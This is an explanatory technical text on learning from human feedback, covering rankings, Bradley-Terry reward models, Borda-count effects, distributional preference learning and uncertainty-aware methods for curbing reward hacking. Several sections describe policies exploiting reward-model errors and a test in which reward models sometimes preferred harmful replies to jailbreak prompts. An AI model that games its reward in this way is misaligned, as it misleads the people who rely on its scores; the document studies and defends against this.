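### Rankings and expert guesses

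Some records contain rankings instead of scores. Bhargava and colleagues study a language model that produces several responses, which a person then ranks. They define a policy's value as the probability that its first choice is also the person's favourite. Old rankings can then help evaluate a new model, if the designers correct for the different responses it would have produced.

Ordinary importance sampling compares the probabilities of ordered lists. Bhargava and colleagues assume that a person's favourite depends on which responses they see, not on the order, so their improved method compares the probabilities of unordered sets. Seven responses have 5,040 possible orders but form only one set, so if people always rank all seven, the weights are 1. On 500 prompts from a public dataset, this method had the lowest error when each list contained more than two responses. With two responses,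 a learned reward model did well because most values were close to 0.5.

Designers can also ask experts about actions that nobody took. Wherever the recorded tutor showed a solution, a teacher could estimate the rating a hint would have earned. If the teacher always gives the correct estimate, 1.2, filling in the coin-flip records with these estimates gives an average of 2.4 and a variance of only 0.96 per session. But if the teacher overrates hints at 1.7, the average rises to 2.9.

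It is safer to use the teacher's answers as the value model in the doubly robust formula. The weights then correct the teacher's optimism, as long as the designers know how the recorded tutor chose its actions. The estimate again averages 2.4, and its variance is 7.26, about half that of the per-decision method.

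## Learning the spread of feedback as well as its average

The methods in the previous section all estimate an average human return. A tutor with a good average may still fail 40% of its students, and designers can see this only if they learn how much the feedback varies. Most of the recent work on learning this variation concerns reward models for language models. Developers usually train these reward models on comparisons instead of scores.

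### Fitting rewards to comparisons

An annotator reads a prompt x and two responses, y and y', and marks the better one. Developers then train a model r(x,y) that gives each response a numerical reward. The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(y beats y') = 1 / (1 + e^(−[r(x,y) − r(x,y')]))

Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of comparisons, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins 95%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only differences between rewards matter, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change these probabilities.

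In this model, both rewards are fixed numbers and only the annotator's choice is random, so the annotator sometimes picks the response with the lower reward. In the HMDP, the reward itself is random. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for measuring uncertainty in reward models, explicitly states the usual assumption that all the randomness in the labels comes from the choice and none from the reward function.

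In the tutoring example, this assumption can hide which action has the higher mean reward. A hint earns 2 or 0, and a solution earns 1. If students try both and pick whichever earned more, hints win 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model fits this result by setting the hint's reward ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, above the solution's. If a successful hint earned only 1.6, solutions would have the higher mean, but hints would still win 60% of comparisons and the fitted gap would still be 0.41.

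### When ratings and comparisons disagree

The same conflict can arise when some people care more strongly than others. Suppose 60% of people value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 3. B has the higher mean rating, at 1.2 compared with 0.6 for A. But if everyone picks the answer they value more, A wins 60% of comparisons.

Noisy choices can remove the conflict, because people with a weak preference more often pick the option they value less. If each person follows the Bradley-Terry model with the values above, A wins only 46% of comparisons, and both kinds of feedback favour B. But noise doesn't always remove the conflict. Suppose 40% of people value A at 5 more than B, and 60% value B at 2.2 more than A. A again wins 46% of comparisons, but its mean value is 0.68 higher than B's.

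Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that if people always pick what they value more, even unlimited comparisons cannot always reveal which answer has the higher mean value. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) extend the result in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* to any continuous model of noisy choice, provided nobody records who made each comparison.

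### The voting rule inside a reward model

If comparison learning does not recover the mean, it must combine people's preferences in some other way. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it follows the Borda count, a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. The Borda count of a response is the average probability that it beats an alternative:

B(y) = average over y' of P(y beats y')

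The proof is short in the version that Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give. With unlimited comparisons and a separate reward for every response, the best-fitting rewards satisfy

B(y) = average over y' of 1 / (1 + e^(−[r(y) − r(y')]))

The right-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a response has a higher fitted reward exactly when it has a higher Borda count. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who assumed that the Bradley-Terry model was correct. The newer result also holds when people differ and no single set of rewards can explain their choices.

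The Borda order matches the order of the means if hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every response. Slips of the finger may add noise of this kind. The tutoring example doesn't meet the condition, because the reward varies for a hint but not for a solution.

Shirali and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally common types of reader.

| Type of reader | Short summary | Medium summary | Long summary |
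|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Prefers short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest mean but the highest Borda count, because two of the three reader types prefer it to either alternative. With Bradley-Terry choices, it wins only 50.3% of comparisons against each of the others. If readers always chose the summary they valued more, it would win two-thirds.

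A Borda count also depends on which alternatives annotators see. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, one group values three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and an equally large group values them at 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest mean. If the third makes up 2% of the sampled alternatives and the other two split the rest equally, the second response also has the highest fitted reward. At 4%, the first response has the highest fitted reward instead, although nobody's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models often generate many paraphrases of the same answer, which could shift the shares like this.

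Some developers replace each split vote with the majority's choice before learning from the comparisons. The learned ranking then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win and ignores how close each contest was.

A Borda count gives extreme values less weight than the mean does, which is fair in some cases and unfair in others. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Comparisons would train the chatbot to leave the grant out, which would badly hurt the few who need it. But they warn that serving whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Annotators can also gain by misreporting under the Borda rule. For example, if medium summaries are the main rival to short ones, an annotator who wants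 short summaries could mark medium ones as worse than long ones to lower their score.

### Predicting a distribution of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the model predicts a range of possible rewards for each response. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for a normal distribution. If an annotator prefers y to y', training minimises

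−log Φ( [μ(y) − μ(y')] / √(σ(y)² + σ(y')²) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A large spread pulls the predicted probability towards 50%, so the model can explain inconsistent choices without shrinking the gap between the means. The other version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of reward levels, which lets it represent two opposed groups.

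The predicted spread is meant to describe variation due to hidden context. It does not shrink to zero with more data, but it can still be wrong. Both versions draw the two rewards independently, even though a single annotator values both responses. In the example with answers A and B, the true distributions would then imply that A wins 48% of comparisons, but A actually wins 60%. Training would therefore favour incorrect distributions that fit the choices better. Siththaranjan and colleagues do not establish when the method recovers the true distribution.

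They tested it on a public dataset from Anthropic in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The reward model's input did not include which instruction the annotator had followed, so the instruction was hidden context. For each model, they calculated r², the share of the variation in reward that the response explains. In the normal version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined, so the method detected the mixture without any labels for it.

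They then gave the models pairs of responses to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into causing harm. One response in each pair was safe and the other complied.

| Reward model trained on the combined data | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal, mean reward | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal, pessimistic | 20.3% | 66.4% |
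| Reward levels, mean reward | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Reward levels, pessimistic | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The pessimistic versions judged each response by the 1st percentile of its predicted rewards. For a prompt about cutting down a stop sign, the normal-distribution model gave the harmful article a higher mean than the refusal but a larger spread, so the refusal had the higher 1st percentile. Without this pessimism, both distributional models did worse than the standard one. The experiment tested only how reward models score responses, not how a chatbot trained on those scores would behave.

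Later work has sought better data rather than a better model of the same data. Shirali and colleagues need two comparisons from each annotator to estimate how much the difference in reward varies between people. They use this variance to correct the predicted choice probabilities. If people choose between answers A and B according to the Bradley-Terry model, the mean difference of −0.6 alone predicts that A wins 35% of comparisons. The correction raises this to 48%, close to the true 46%. An exact method is possible if every type of person labels every pair, but Shirali and colleagues prove that it can learn only from the pairs on which all types agree.

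Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that when annotators differ in unrecorded ways, developers need preferences over three responses, not just two.

### Feedback spread and model uncertainty

A reward model can be unsure about a response because people disagree about it, or because it has seen too little data. Feedback spread is the variation in the feedback itself, which more data do not remove. Model uncertainty is ignorance of the feedback's distribution, which more data reduce. Researchers call them aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. If θ stands for everything the model has to learn, the total variance of a reward is

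Var(r) = E[Var(r|θ)] + Var(E[r|θ])

with feedback spread as the first term and model uncertainty as the second.

Suppose 10,000 students have each rated a hint, and 60% gave it 2 while the rest gave it 0. The tutor's designers also have a new animation that nobody has rated. They know every student will give it the same reward, but that reward could be anything from 0 to 2.

| Standard deviation | Hint with 10,000 ratings | Animation with no ratings |
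|---|---|---|
| Feedback spread | 0.98 | 0 |
| Model uncertainty about the mean | 0.01 | 0.58 |

A single rating would settle the animation's value. Another million ratings of the hint would leave its spread at 0.98.

Distributional preference learning aims to measure the spread of feedback. Most of the methods from 2025 and 2026 aim to measure model uncertainty, because a policy can exploit a reward model's errors to earn high rewards for bad answers, a problem known as reward hacking.

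### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained separately, usually from different random starting points. Their predictions agree where the data determine the answer and differ where the data are sparse, so their disagreement serves as an estimate of model uncertainty. It does not measure feedback spread, because with enough labels every model learns that hints win 60% of the time, and the disagreement disappears.

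Comparisons don't determine the overall level of the rewards, so two models can agree on every comparison and still differ by 10 on every score. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a term to the training objective that keeps each model's rewards centred on zero, and describes this step as crucial and often overlooked.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same comparisons with the same settings, and found that they gave widely different scores to the same response. To make a policy cautious about such scores, they charge it more for changing the probability of responses with uncertain rewards. If π₀ is the original policy, R the estimated reward and σ² its variance, the new policy π maximises the average of

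R(x,y) − η σ²(x,y) log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

The constant η sets the strength of the charge. For the best policy,

log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] = [R(x,y) − c] / (η σ²(x,y)) − 1

where c makes the probabilities sum to 1. (The paper's formula leaves out c, which would make the policy depend on the arbitrary level of the rewards.) As the variance grows, the ratio of new to old probability approaches 1/e. A response with a very uncertain reward therefore loses almost two-thirds of its original probability, however high its estimated reward.

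Banerjee and colleagues also prove that caution does not make a policy more likely to end up worse than the original. Their proof covers a different penalty, based on squared changes in probability, which would keep the probability of a very uncertain response close to its starting value.

In a simulation with three possible answers, 39% of ordinary policies did worse than choosing at random, compared with 0.15% of cautious ones. Banerjee and colleagues then trained 80 ordinary and 80 cautious versions of GPT-2, an early language model, using the average score of ten reward models. A larger reward model scored 29% of the ordinary versions below the original GPT-2, but only 5% of the cautious ones. Caution made the results of training more predictable but did not significantly change the average reward.

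In six further tests, the variance came from language models' guesses at the range of scores that a diverse population would give a text for its beauty, with wider ranges meaning more disagreement. The training treated this spread in feedback as error. The share of policies that did worse than the original fell in all six tests, in one case from 36% to 7%. However, the tests used the midpoint of the range as the "true" reward, so a text that divided readers could never count as better than its average score.

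### Bayesian last layers

Running ten reward models is expensive. A cheaper method keeps one language model fixed, uses it to turn each response into a list of features z, and treats only the final step as uncertain. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, and Bayes' rule gives a normal distribution over the weights. In the version that *RewardUQ* tested, the uncertainty of a reward is

u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), where H = Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI

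The sum runs over all comparisons, z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the preferred and rejected responses, and I is the identity matrix. The constant λ sets how certain the model is before it sees any data. Suppose λ = 1 and the responses in 999 comparisons differ by 1 in a single feature and never in another. The uncertainty is then 1/√1000, or about 0.03, for one unit of the first feature and 1 for one unit of the second. H does not depend on how annotators voted, so u measures only model uncertainty and is the same whether they were unanimous or evenly split.

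*RewardUQ* compared the Bayesian last layer with two kinds of ensemble and with dropout, which switches off random parts of one model and records how much the reward changes. Its score rises with confident correct predictions and falls with confident wrong ones. The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings, but an ensemble of small networks beat it on one of the three training datasets.

The starting model and its size mattered more than the method. Methods that keep the language model fixed did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model, but most earlier studies had not used such a model. Larger models brought diminishing gains. *RewardUQ* attributes this to overconfidence, because confident wrong predictions decreased more slowly with model size than confident correct ones increased. *RewardUQ* did not train any policies, so these results do not show which method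 best prevents reward hacking.

### A model with both kinds of uncertainty

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, try to represent both kinds of uncertainty at once. Their model builds a reward from many factors:

r = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + …

Each θ is the strength of a factor in one response, and each Φ is a weight that applies to all responses. None can be negative. The θs are random to represent ambiguity in people's preferences, and the Φs to represent model uncertainty. Training pulls most of them towards zero. If the weight on a factor such as length reaches zero, a policy can no longer raise its reward by writing longer answers.

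In tests with a small language model and 40,000 comparisons, accuracy on new comparisons rose from 68.8% for an ordinary reward model to 74.2%. On examples where the worse response was deliberately longer, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.49 to 0.12. The advantage grew when Duan and colleagues corrupted some labels, reaching up to 16.7 percentage points with 40% noise.

The effect on trained policies was less consistent. One language model's average accuracy over eight benchmarks rose from 67.5% to 75.0%, but two-thirds of the gain came from a single trivia test. A second model's average barely changed, from 62.1% to 62.3%. (These baselines are averages of the individual results in the paper, which states lower baselines.) Two experts also compared 50 pairs of answers from the first model before and after training. On average, they preferred the trained version in 51%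 of cases and the original in 31%. This is encouraging, but the sample is small.

These tests measure the value of the whole design. They do not show whether the θs capture disagreement and the Φs capture ignorance, or whether the pull towards zero alone would have been enough.

### One formula for several kinds of caution

Developers with an ensemble can train a policy on the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula. They imagine an adversary who may replace the distribution of possible rewards with a worse one but pays for moving away from the original. The reward that remains after the adversary's best move is

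r̃ = −η log E[e^(−r/η)]

Here η is the penalty per unit of Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. Suppose six of ten reward models score a response at 2 and the other four at 0. With η = 1, the adversary raises the weight on the low scores from 40% to 83%, and the effective reward falls from 1.2 to 0.73.

| η | Effective reward | Approximation μ − σ²/2η |
|---|---|---|
| very large | 1.20 | 1.20 |
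| 10 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | −3.60 |
| close to 0 | 0 | falls without limit |

A very large η gives the average score, and an η close to 0 gives the lowest. The approximation in the last column is exact if the possible rewards follow a normal distribution, as they do with a Bayesian last layer. With separate scores from ten models and a small η, the approximation can fall far below the lowest score.

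For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues set η equal to the strength of the penalty that keeps the policy close to the original model, though developers could set the two separately. Setting them equal makes caution greatest when the policy has the most freedom to exploit errors.

A different derivation, which treats the policy as the result of Bayesian inference, reverses both minus signs in the formula. The same ten scores then give an effective reward of 1.58, so uncertainty makes the response more attractive. Both versions can be derived mathematically, so the reason to prefer the cautious one is the danger of reward hacking.

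The formula also depends on an accurate estimate of the distribution. With five reward models, the estimated variance is typically off by about 71%. If the reward models share a flaw, such as a bias toward long answers, they will give a bad response similar wrong scores, and no rule for combining those scores can detect the error. Hahami and colleagues trained no models, so their analysis explains the existing rules but does not show that the unified formula works better.

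### Whether to penalise disagreement

The formula gives the same result wherever the variation comes from. If the six scores of 2 and four scores of 0 came from students instead of reward models, a hint would still have an effective reward of 0.73, so the tutor would show solutions and the average reward would fall from 1.2 to 1. In this case the designers know exactly how students react, so there is no error to guard against.

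The main objection to penalising spread is that it suppresses answers on which people reasonably differ. Of the three summaries, the short and long versions each have a variance of 3.56 and the medium one has none. Subtracting even a tenth of the variance from the mean ranks the medium summary first, although only a third of readers like it most, and they prefer it only slightly. Comparison learning can already have this effect, and a penalty on spread would add to it. Halpern and colleagues describe a classic criticism of the Borda count, that it favours bland responses over distinctive ones with both strong supporters and strong opponents.

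Defenders of the penalty reply that a policy will exploit the reward model's errors. Suppose ten answers are all worth 1, and the reward model estimates each with an independent error whose standard deviation is 0.5. The highest of the ten estimates will average 1.77. If an eleventh answer has a well-established value of 1.3, a policy that picks the highest estimate will reject it 96% of the time. A policy that searches through thousands of answers will find even larger errors.

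The reply is convincing for model uncertainty, but the objection is about the spread of feedback. If designers could measure the two separately, they could penalise model uncertainty during training and decide separately how much to protect the people who would get the worst results, as in risk-averse planning. The jailbreak experiment shows that a penalty on spread can also be useful. The low rewards in that experiment came from annotators judging harm, so using a low percentile protected against harm.

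Even a penalty on model uncertainty lowers the reward of divisive answers more at first. After n independent ratings, the squared error of the estimated mean is 0.96/n on average for a hint and 0 for a solution. With η = 1, the formula μ − σ²/2η subtracts about 0.05 from the hint's reward after 10 ratings and 0.0005 after 1,000. A penalty on the feedback spread would stay at 0.48 however many students rated the hint.

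Developers can also tailor rewards to each user. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) infer a hidden variable for each user and predict rewards that depend on it. Readers who prefer short summaries could then get them. This method needs some evidence of what the user likes, which a new user may not have given.

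*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) treats the preferences of different groups as separate goals. It looks for policies where any change that helps one group would hurt another. In the summary example, all three lengths meet this condition, so developers would still have to decide which readers to serve.
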